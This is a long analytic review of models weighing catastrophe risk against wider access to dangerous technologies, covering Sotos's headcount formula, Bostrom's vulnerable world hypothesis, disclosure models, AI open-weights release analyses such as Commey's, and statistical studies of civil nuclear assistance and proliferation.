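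The value of P is even less certain. Sotos offers no measurement to support the figure of one in a million and thinks the true figure is probably higher. Righetti's estimate for engineered viruses suggests a lower one, since it implies that each capable person has roughly a 1-in-60-million chance per year of starting an epidemic, which would itself fall far short of ending civilisation. Much of the gap arises because P is the chance that someone both tries and completely succeeds, and one in a million is much more plausible as the chance of trying alone. If one capable person in a million tried each year and only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the median for 180,000 people would be nearly 3,900 years.

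Nobody knows P, and putting the average of everyone's guesses into the formula can make survival look much less likely than it should. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) describes the same problem with the Drake equation, which multiplies several guesses together to estimate the number of alien civilisations. If a coin toss had decided whether there were a great many civilisations or none, the average would be large, but there would still be an even chance of seeing none. Similarly, suppose P is equally likely to be one in a million or one in ten billion. With 180,000 capable people, surviving a century is almost impossible in the first case and almost certain in the second, so the overall chance is about 50%. Using the average value of P gives about 1 in 8,000. The argument also weakens the case for Cooper's model as an explanation of the empty sky, since life may just be rare.

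The formula also keeps E and P constant, so it predicts eventual collapse for any P above zero. If a thousand people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of destroying civilisation, the median time until collapse is 693 years. If the number of people doubled every ten years, the median would drop to about 56 years. If the total yearly risk instead fell by 1% a year, perhaps because people learned from smaller attacks, civilisation would have about a 90% chance of never being destroyed this way. Sotos expects defence to lag behind attack in biology, but his formula has no term for either learning or defence.

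These problems make the predicted dates close to worthless. The formula is more useful for comparing policies, because an error in P cancels out when it affects both policies equally.

### What wider access does to the stake argument

Protective measures can reduce either the number of people able to cause a catastrophe (E) or the chance that they do it (P). Sotos credits both kinds of measure with containing nuclear weapons for 75 years, and thinks that reducing P is as urgent as reducing E but probably harder. The stake argument is about P, but giving people the technology itself as their stake also raises E, so any reduction in P has to be weighed against that increase.

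| Policy | People able to end civilisation | Yearly chance for each | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the technology, share nothing | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 693 years |
| Restrict the technology, share its benefits | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 6,930 years |
| Share the technology; the stake cuts P tenfold | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 69 years |
| Share the technology; the stake cuts P a hundredfold | 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 693 years |

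If access grows a hundredfold and the new stake makes everyone ten times less likely to attack, median survival still falls from 693 years to 69. To keep it from falling, each person's probability of attacking (P) has to drop by the same factor as the number of people with access (E) rises. A policy that cut people's willingness to commit mass murder tenfold would be an extraordinary success, yet it would offset only a tenfold increase in access. Sharing the technology's benefits without sharing the technology itself avoids this trade-off.

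The comparison overstates how much release increases E, because it counts everyone who receives the technology as newly capable. If 50,000 of the 100,000 could already have used a substitute, release only doubles E, and a stake that halved P would offset the increase.

In Sotos's formula, each additional capable person shortens median survival by less than the one before. Adding one person to 3,000 shortens it by 28 days, while adding one to 30,000 shortens it by less than seven hours. Sotos therefore argues that a hostile superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, would add little risk to a world where many people can already end civilisation. He worries more about narrower biological software that increases the number of such people. The shrinking loss is a poor reason to publish a dangerous tool, although it seems to favour release, because each newcomer adds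 the same yearly risk as the last. The loss looks small only because median survival is already so short. A published tool also rarely reaches just one more person.

### When a few people carry nearly all the risk

People differ enormously in how likely they are to attempt mass murder, and Sotos allows for this in an appendix. As long as nobody's yearly chance exceeds about one in ten, a person who is k times as dangerous as the others counts as k people. Sotos calculates that if just one of the 2,755 billionaires had a 15% chance of ending civilisation each year, median survival would drop from 251 years to 4.2.

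The difference greatly affects the stake argument. A technology might have a million ordinary holders, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending civilisation in a year, and ten dangerous holders, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance. The ordinary holders would together contribute a yearly risk of 0.1%, and the dangerous holders about 10%, or 99% of the total. At that total risk, the median time until someone ends civilisation would be about seven years.

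Suppose a programme gives the million ordinary holders such a large stake that their risk falls to zero. The median time to a catastrophe rises by about 25 days. Halving the risk from the ten instead would nearly double the median, to between 13 and 14 years, and keeping the technology away from them altogether would raise it to 693 years. A stake therefore helps much only if it reaches the dangerous few, who are probably the people who care least about it. An average can hide how much of the risk comes from these few. In the example, the average holder has about a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a survey of typical holders would find almost nobody worth worrying about.

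Unequal risk also undermines one of Sotos's conclusions. He thinks biology now poses more danger than nuclear weapons because far more people can use it, and he counts only two people whose decision could trigger a global nuclear catastrophe. But if each of those two had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, together they would be as dangerous as 20,000 biologists who each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. National leaders are also much easier to influence with treaties, trade and threats than an unknown biologist, so the stake argument may be strongest for leaders, who add almost nothing to a simple headcount.

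The assumption that people act independently is also doubtful. If an attack takes a team, the model should count capable groups, which may be far fewer than capable people. But violent people do find each other, and a movement like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo can recruit specialists who would never have acted alone. Attacks may also inspire imitators. If one success or near-success raises P for everyone else, attacks will cluster, and a decade without one is less reassuring than the formula implies.

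### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The ten dangerous holders resemble what Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) calls the "apocalyptic residual", actors who would destroy civilisation "even at high cost to themselves". Bostrom thinks any large population will contain some, whether moved by hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he thinks humanity has avoided one so far through luck. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

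- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are involved.
- Motives vary widely, and some actors belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

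Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this and wants to keep it secret. His colleagues have little reason to stop publishing unless he explains the danger, but explaining it spreads the secret. Even a government ban on physics would eventually fail, because researchers would guess the reason for it and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. The thought experiment is often useful to people who favour restriction, but it offers nearly as little hope for secrecy as for free access, and Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best.

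A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still count as a black ball. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a biological agent that could kill billions in a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

He is correspondingly pessimistic about changing people's motives. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy means of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that the number of willing attackers needed to devastate civilisation is uncertain, and might be one with some technologies and thousands with others. Suppose that this number could lie anywhere across several powers of ten, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the residual then prevents disaster only if the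 required number falls between the residual's old size and its new one, an interval of about three-tenths of one power of ten. If the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, halving the residual prevents about 10% of disasters, and if it spans six, about 5%.

Sotos's formula appears to contradict this, since halving the number of dangerous people halves the yearly risk. The disagreement is mostly about cases where the risk is already overwhelming. If 180,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing collapse, halving their number raises the median time to collapse from about four years to about eight, and surviving a century remains very unlikely. If the total yearly risk is one in a thousand, halving it cuts the risk over a century from about 10% to about 5%, which is a worthwhile reduction. Giving people a stake therefore does the most good while capable attackers are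 still rare, and it is not enough once many determined people have the means.

Bostrom describes two cases in which changing motives could help much more. In the first, a dangerous new technique may initially need specialised equipment that only the staff of certain laboratories can use. Screening applicants for those jobs could then reduce the risk for several years. In the second, a technology gives powerful states an incentive to attack first. A more peaceful attitude in a few governments could then make a large difference, and Bostrom remarks that the situation would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bohr hoped openness would achieve something similar between the great powers.

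### Surveillance as a remedy

Bostrom thinks that only extremely effective preventive policing offers general protection against an easy means of mass destruction. He illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and passes suspicious behaviour to officials, who can question the wearer or send the police. The tag blurs intimate images, and a separate system monitors the officials. Bostrom also describes measures against particular dangers, such as background checks in some laboratories, and having a few monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. These measures control access and require far less of ordinary people than the panopticon would.

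The panopticon provides a one-sided form of openness. It makes citizens visible to the state, but another country's government learns nothing from it unless it can also see the recordings. A government could use the system to protect its own secret weapons programme from whistleblowers. Bostrom says almost nothing about such drawbacks, but warns readers not to infer from this that the objections are weak.

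In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that surveillance might enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He argues that repression radicalises people, so stronger policing could create more potential attackers, which would then seem to justify even stronger policing. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who loses faith in humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković would put more effort into limiting totalitarianism and deradicalising potential attackers, although he accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

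His mechanism is plausible, but neither a novel nor general scholarship on totalitarianism can show how large the effect is. The size matters because effective surveillance could do more good than harm even if it radicalised many people. If a system stopped nine attacks out of ten, the number of would-be attackers would have to grow more than tenfold before the system did more harm than good. If it stopped only half, a doubling would cancel the benefit, so the worst realistic option is an intrusive system that misses many attacks.

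Ćirković also questions the image of the urn, because engineers do not invent at random. New technologies develop from related ones, so he suggests mapping the possibilities in advance and avoiding the dangerous ones. He expects critics to call this too complex, and replies that experts have often declared feasible technologies impossible. A more serious difficulty is that a good map of undiscovered dangers would be extremely useful to an attacker, so whoever made it would face Szilard's dilemma over whom to show it to.

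Bostrom's argument leaves a gap between showing that the world may be vulnerable and justifying permanent surveillance. The world could be vulnerable to some future technology without anyone knowing which one or when it will arrive, while surveillance has drawbacks from the first day. The case for surveillance is much stronger once a specific, easy method of mass destruction exists, but Bostrom points out that by then it may be too late to build the system.

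### Well-meaning people who act alone

People who wish no harm can also spread dangerous access. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on personal judgement alone, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

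Suppose that several laboratories independently discover the same hazardous result, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory judges honestly whether to publish but has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. The result becomes public if even one laboratory publishes it, so the chance of publication rises from 5% with one laboratory to 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

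The arithmetic is the same as in Sotos's model, with honest error in place of malice, but the remedies are different. Giving researchers a larger stake in the outcome would not help, because they already want the best for everyone. They need to know what the others think, because a laboratory that learns that forty-nine competent colleagues have decided against publishing has a strong reason to doubt its own judgment. A well-intentioned publication can still supply the means for misuse, since it may raise E by thousands of people, including a few from the apocalyptic residual.

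Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that individuals who act without society's consent often do good, and points out that the three concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker for technologies that could kill millions, because a long record of beneficial disobedience is little evidence about a mistake that nobody can reverse. Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem, since one overcautious laboratory could block a vaccine.

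Consultation is the obvious compromise, but it is hardest to arrange for the most dangerous results. A laboratory has to describe a result to get advice on it, and each person it consults could also publish it.

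## Models of whether release helps attackers or defenders more

Sotos's formula includes the number of people who could attack but not the number who might use the same technology to stop them. Supporters of wide access think this is a serious omission, because people who want to prevent a catastrophe greatly outnumber those who want to cause one.

### The many-hands argument

OpenAI's founders relied on this argument when they set up the non-profit laboratory in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) said in its founding announcement that it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the sentence a day later with "safely" at the end, a word missing from the version on OpenAI's website.

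The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether sharing their work would empower a "Dr. Evil". In the interview, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?*, Sam Altman answered that most people are good and can together restrain those who are not. He expected many AI systems to restrain bad actors in the same way. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes one founder as saying that the best defence against misuse is to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

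Well-meaning users cannot stop an epidemic just by outnumbering attackers and having the same software. They also have to learn of the threat, find a countermeasure and get it to the people at risk in time.

OpenAI's founders soon narrowed what they meant by openness from free access to shared benefits. OpenAI (2024) published an email in which its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied, "Yup". In *Our principles*, OpenAI still promises to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", but a company can do that through accounts it controls.

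Bostrom's 2017 analysis of openness in AI development raised a different problem, which is that openness could make the race to build advanced AI closer and leave developers less time for safety work. A developer with a one-year lead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, but would lose the race by doing so if publishing code and research had cut the lead to one month. Bostrom thought that a closer race would matter most when advanced AI is near, and that the short-term effects of more openness were mostly good. Bostrom added that the long-term value of openness may depend on whether the aim is to benefit people alive now or to count future generations equally.

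### When a government should publish what terrorists might use

Governments faced a similar choice after the attacks of September 2001, when American officials withdrew much information about infrastructure from public view. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) models when such secrecy makes sense. It first considers general information, such as maps of communication networks, which attackers or defenders could analyse to find unknown weaknesses.

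1. The government decides how much to publish.
2. The government and the terrorists both search a limited set of possible targets for weak points. Published information speeds up both searches.
3. The government protects the weak points it finds. Terrorists who keep searching may discover a better target, but they spend resources and give the government more time.
4. Eventually the terrorists stop searching and attack the best target they have found.

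The result depends on which side makes better use of the information. If the government's side is much faster, the terrorists gain so little from searching that they attack early and seldom hit anything valuable. If the terrorists are much faster, any publication is harmful. Between these extremes, publication becomes more attractive as the government's advantage grows.

Shapiro and Siegel give the example of a US border programme that checked visitors' fingerprints. Two outside researchers used published data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could get past the system by presenting poor-quality prints. They also found that scanning more fingers from anyone whose prints were poor improved the system, even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked. The programme moved to adopt a version of this remedy.

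The choice is different when officials already know about a particular weakness. Publishing it makes terrorists more likely to learn of the target, but it may also lead to better protection. In the simplest case, with one target that terrorists will attack if they know about it, the government should compare this product before and after publication:

*chance that terrorists know about the target × chance that an attack succeeds*

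Suppose there is a 20% chance that terrorists know about a chemical store, and a 60% chance that an attack on it would succeed. The risk is 12%. If publication raises the chance that they know to 80% and halves the chance of success to 30%, the risk doubles to 24%. But if the store is so conspicuous that the chance they know was already 80%, publication can raise it only to 100%, and the risk falls from 48% to 30%. Shapiro and Siegel would therefore keep quiet about a gap in airport explosives detection that takes research to find, but see much less reason for secrecy about chemical trains that anyone can watch passing near the US Capitol.

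When there are several targets, protecting one may just lead attackers to choose another. A government might therefore keep a weakness secret because publicising and repairing it would divert an attack to a target the government values more.

Officials could also warn a target's owner privately, but Shapiro and Siegel see two problems with relying on this. First, private owners bear only part of the damage from an attack, so they tend to spend too little on protection unless the public or a regulator pressures them. Second, officials have to know whom to consult. The managers of the fingerprint programme had never considered that visitors might evade it with poor prints, so they had no reason to look for experts on the problem.

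Shapiro and Siegel also surveyed 186 homeland security officials. Two-thirds reported that secrecy had increased since 2000, and 60% thought the changes in information control had made no difference to safety or had reduced it. Forty per cent gave a lot of weight to the political backlash they might face if terrorists attacked a target they had publicised. The officials were all alumni of one training centre, and only 38% of those invited replied. Their answers are better evidence of how officials make these decisions than of whether secrecy worked.

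The case for publication depends heavily on the assumption that defenders have better analysts. This was reasonable in 2010, when a small terrorist group had to analyse everything itself. AI systems that can do some of the analysis may reduce defenders' advantage, though defenders can use them too. The search model also assumes that a government which finds a weakness can do something about it. That is often true of a weakness in a fingerprint check, but much less certain for a new disease.

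### Whether a fix exists and can spread

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that the decision to publish depends largely on whether a fix is possible. They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. The same question applies to defenders, since publication does little to help a technology company whose own researchers would have had the idea.

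Readers must also be able to use what they learn. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. What researchers publish can also affect who benefits. A paper containing only the main idea is most useful to experts. Adding code helps less skilled users, and adding a trained model helps those who could not afford to train one.

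Defenders then need an effective countermeasure and a practical way to distribute it. The answers vary widely between technologies.

| Published knowledge | Is there a fix? | How does the fix reach people? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Automatic updates, or one change to a website |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes a vaccine or treatment | Production, then treatment of each person |
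| A weakness in master-key locks | A different kind of lock | Replacement, building by building |
| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against the bomb | There is nothing to distribute |
| How to fake a familiar voice | Detection software, or less trust in voices | Monitoring of calls, or a change in everyone's habits |

Software security researchers usually tell the vendor about a flaw before publishing it. This works because the vendor can often remove the flaw completely and send the patch to millions of machines. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret may gain little time.

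In biology, any of these conditions can fail. Scientific discoveries are normally harder to make than software flaws are to find, so secrecy may delay an attacker for longer. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that HIV still has no vaccine. Even a good vaccine takes time to test, manufacture and give to people. And knowing how to make a virus more dangerous may not reveal how to treat the disease it causes.

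But publication is sometimes the better choice in biology. Shapiro and Siegel observe that publishing the genomes of disease organisms can help companies develop vaccines for new strains, which may free money that governments would otherwise spend on stockpiling medicines. Similarly, withholding the sequence of the disputed botulinum toxin limited work on a treatment. Publication is easier to justify when researchers have a realistic route to a treatment and attackers would need a long time to use the information.

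AI researchers have borrowed heavily from software security. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, it described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Critics used arguments from the same field to demand more openness, saying that attackers could easily build their own version and that defenders needed the model to prepare.

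Shevlane and Dafoe think that both sides relied too much on the comparison with software security, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. Recognising people by voice is useful, and no software update can replace the habit. Detection software may help, but running it on every call would be expensive and intrusive, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

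They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main examples were fake voices and text, which fit the argument well. Releasing an AI model that finds software flaws is more like publishing the flaws themselves, since the model can also help programmers write patches. It may still help attackers sooner, because they need only one working attack while defenders have to test patches and install them everywhere.

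### What happens when both sides become more capable

A widely released tool may improve both attackers' and defenders' abilities. In Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's 2019 models of ground invasions and attacks on software, extra investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

In a simple example, a program has ten hidden flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defenders repair every flaw they find, so the attackers must find at least one that the defenders missed.

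| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Chance that attackers have a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The danger is greatest when both sides are moderately good at finding software flaws. If both search badly, attackers usually find nothing, and if both search very well, defenders have usually already fixed whatever attackers find. A release that improves everyone's search could therefore make software less safe for several years and safer after that. Early damage would not prove that openness had failed in the long run, but it would not guarantee a later improvement either.

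The improvement depends on flaws running out. If programmers add new flaws as fast as others repair old ones, defenders may never reach the safer stage. The problem could be worse in biology if attackers can keep altering a pathogen to evade each new treatment. Catastrophic misuse during the dangerous middle stage might also do damage that no later improvement could reverse.

### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of particular releases in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first specifies a threat, then estimates how serious it is without the model and how well existing defences address it. The analyst next looks for evidence that the model makes the threat worse, considers how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

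Under this method, a model's ability to answer a dangerous question is weak evidence against releasing it. If an attacker has a 10% chance of success using a search engine and an older model, and an 11% chance with the new model, the marginal risk is one percentage point. That increase is tolerable for a minor fraud but very serious for an attack that could kill millions.

Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with part of this reasoning. They think researchers should ignore the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same result, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose ten laboratories have equally dangerous models. Each can argue that its own release will add little risk because one of the other nine is bound to release a model anyway. If they all accept this argument, all ten models become public.

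Both approaches are reasonable in different circumstances. An analyst should include a substitute in the starting risk once it is public, because nobody can recall it. The case for including a substitute that exists only in another laboratory's plans is weaker, because the laboratories may still be able to agree to hold back, and treating its release as inevitable can make it more likely.

### Whom restriction delays

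Commey's preprint *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models one part of marginal risk mathematically. Its main idea is that restricting an AI model delays only people who have no other route to a comparable capability. A government agency might steal the model, buy access through an intermediary or develop its own, while a hospital's security team might have to wait.

The model includes sophisticated adversaries, who actively look for substitutes, and opportunistic attackers, who become more numerous when access is easy. It also includes a large and scattered population of defenders. Commey compares four policies:

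- *Controlled access*, through a provider.
- *Defender-first access*, in which selected defenders have the model for a period before public release.
- *Safeguarded open weights*, which come with default protections.
- *Minimally restricted open weights*, which come with few or no protections.

Each kind of actor finds an adequate substitute at a rate λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, so a rate of 4 means three months and a rate of 0.5 means two years. In a model with constant rates, an actor's chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth *q* to that actor, then:

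*expected capability added by release = q × e^(−λt)*

Release adds little to an actor who would probably have found a substitute by then. If the capability is equally useful to both sides, release adds more to whichever side finds substitutes more slowly. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. The table shows three cases after one year. The first uses the substitution rates from Commey's baseline, and the other two are his examples of cases where release adds more to the adversary.

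| Case | Adversary: λ and q | Defender: λ and q | Added to adversary | Added to defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary finds substitutes somewhat faster | 0.95 and 1 | 0.70 and 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defender finds substitutes much faster | 0.2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Capability is much more useful for attack | 2 and 5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the second case, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversary as to the defender. In the third, the adversary is much better at finding substitutes, but the model is so useful for attack that release still helps the adversary slightly more than the defender.

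If opportunistic attackers have a λ close to zero, release gives them almost the full value of *q*, however far ahead the analyst looks. These attackers are the main concern in headcount models. Well-equipped adversaries have their own substitutes, so restricting their access is unlikely to achieve much, but this does not show that release is safe. An analyst still has to estimate how much harm the newly equipped attackers would do and compare it with how much the newly equipped defenders would prevent.

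### Giving defenders a head start

Defender-first access looks like an obvious compromise, but selected defenders gain a real head start only if they put protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, the adversary finds substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, then:

*chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

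The first part is the chance that the defenders finish before the adversary if both sides have unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average, the adversary needs three months, and the window lasts one year. The chance of success is only about 11%, and even an unlimited window would not raise it above one in nine. In his baseline, defenders take about five months on average and the adversary just over a year, so a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. The length of a head start therefore means little without evidence of how fast the recipients work.

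Even 70% may be too high. The formula describes a single typical deployment and leaves out faulty fixes, leaks from the selected defenders, and organisations outside the programme. A large technology company may protect its own systems within the window while thousands of small utilities remain exposed.

Commey compares this window to the period that a software vendor gets to fix a flaw before disclosure, which Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled in 2008. In their model, vendors typically release patches later than would be best for society. A planner can shorten the period to make vendors patch sooner, but immediate disclosure would expose users before any patch was ready, so the best delay balances the two effects.

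Their result shows a weakness in Commey's formula, which treats the defenders' speed as fixed, so a longer window always increases their chance of success. If a deadline makes defenders work faster, a shorter window could protect more people. This seems most likely when recipients can fix the problem but have little commercial reason to do it quickly. A deadline would not help much if they were already working as fast as they could, as medical researchers might be during an outbreak.

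### Which release policy wins

Commey ranks the four policies by adding up their harms and benefits over time. The benefits include defence, privacy, competition and local control. He applies an extra penalty to open weights because nobody can recall them. He assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove default protections, but that the protections still deter some casual misuse. In the baseline, the protections prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the value of defensive work by 13%.

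Each policy is best under some assumptions. Minimally restricted weights are best when opportunistic misuse is very rare, because restrictions hinder defenders and there is little misuse to prevent. Safeguarded open weights are best at moderate levels of misuse, and defender-first access is best when misuse is more common. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

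With the baseline values, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then release the model publicly with safeguards. This does only slightly better than releasing it with safeguards immediately, and 1.72 years is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed. He warns against treating that figure as a recommendation.

Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of them, defender-first access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. He chose the values and ranges for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so these shares describe only the combinations he tested and are not probabilities.

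The share of points each policy wins depends heavily on the ranges. Controlled access wins at 7.7% of points when Commey narrows the ranges and at 32.3% when he widens them, which puts it almost level with safeguarded open weights, at 33.4%. Someone could make either policy look better by choosing different limits, without changing the equations.

A policy can also win for reasons that have little to do with safety. Controlled access wins at 31.5% of points in the quarter of the tests where release has the smallest additional benefits, but at 6.5% in the quarter where those benefits are largest. Release could therefore win because it helps businesses and protects privacy, even if it also increases misuse. Counting these benefits is a legitimate way to judge overall welfare, but it does not show whether release makes catastrophe more likely.

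The model is least informative about the largest disasters. Commey takes the penalty for rare, irreversible losses as an input, so an analyst who is more worried about them enters a larger number. He also keeps the discount rate at 0.35 a year in all the tests, which gives harm ten years away only about 3% of the weight of the same harm today. This is a strong assumption for open weights, which may circulate for much longer than ten years. The separate penalty for open release could make up for it only if the analyst sets that penalty high enough.

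The assumption that actors find substitutes independently is also doubtful for AI. When a foreign company publishes a comparable model, adversaries and defenders can both download it on the same day. How quickly each side can use it then matters more than who found it first. Commey models this by adding delays between publication and effective use. At his baseline settings, immediate safeguarded release beats defender-first access only if defenders put the model to use before sophisticated adversaries do.

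Deciding on a real release would require several numbers that Commey says nobody has measured, including how long adversaries and defenders take to find substitutes, how quickly access leads to working protection, and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work. It would also require knowing how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do. For catastrophic misuse, the last two could outweigh the others, because one newly capable attacker might do more damage than thousands of extra defenders could prevent.

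## Civil nuclear assistance and weapons programmes: statistical studies

Commey's model of AI release, like most models of access, depends on several numbers that nobody has measured. Nuclear technology, by contrast, has a long record. Since the 1950s a few supplier countries have given others reactors, fuel and training on condition that they not use them for weapons, and political scientists have compared what recipients and non-recipients did next. This is the fullest historical test of whether sharing a technology's benefits can persuade recipients not to misuse it.

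These studies measure whether a government tried to build a nuclear weapon or succeeded in building one. Neither outcome amounts to catastrophic misuse, as no country has used one in war since 1945, but a government has to acquire a weapon before it can misuse it.

### The Atoms for Peace bargain

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear material contribute some of it to an international agency, which would put it to use in farming, medicine and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with two tasks that can conflict. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose, so it inspects the countries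 that receive nuclear technology.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the bargain to most of the world. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the parties to help one another obtain it. Critics regard this as a loophole because peaceful technology can include enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and both types of plant can also make material for a bomb.

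Suppliers can add conditions of their own. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Security*, published by the American Foreign Service Association, US law allows nuclear energy cooperation only with countries that have agreed to safeguards on what they receive and promised not to use it to develop weapons. Since 1978 the United States has also required countries without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards, which cover their other nuclear facilities too, wherever they got them (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

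Suppliers were much less careful in the early years. For example, they exported sizeable quantities of weapons-grade uranium as fuel for research reactors around the world (Hymans 2011, *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*). A study that covers the whole period therefore averages over agreements with very different terms.

### Assisted countries and weapons programmes

In the 1960s, Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the separation between civilian and military nuclear technology meant little. Many more people agreed in 1974, when India tested what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Large statistical tests of this argument came decades later.

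The best-known statistical study is *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), which uses data on more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire nuclear weapons. The association was strongest for countries that also faced security threats. It held even for help that most people considered harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann supported the statistics with short histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes, and concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

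Fuhrmann had developed the argument in his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. In his account, assistance creates a nuclear bureaucracy and trained scientists, which makes a government more willing to start a weapons programme. It also supplies technology and skill, which makes the programme more likely to succeed. The dissertation used Cox regression, which compares countries that start a programme at a given time with those that could have started one then but did not.

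The link with security threats fits this account, because a cheaper bomb matters only to a government that has reason to want one. But the same link would also appear if assistance had no effect, since a threatened government has more reason both to want a bomb and to ask for nuclear help.

Counting agreements is a crude way to measure assistance, because one agreement may lead to a power station and another to nothing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) points out that American agreements are frameworks that do not themselves authorise any particular transfer. Two later studies used narrower measures.

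Matthew Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) examined only sensitive assistance, defined as transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. He found that countries receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, which is unsurprising, since these are the technologies a bomb requires. Suppliers could once export reprocessing technology openly as part of civil cooperation, but Hymans notes that such transfers now take place mainly through illicit networks. Kroenig's finding therefore mainly supports continuing to restrict these transfers, and is much less relevant to ordinary reactors.

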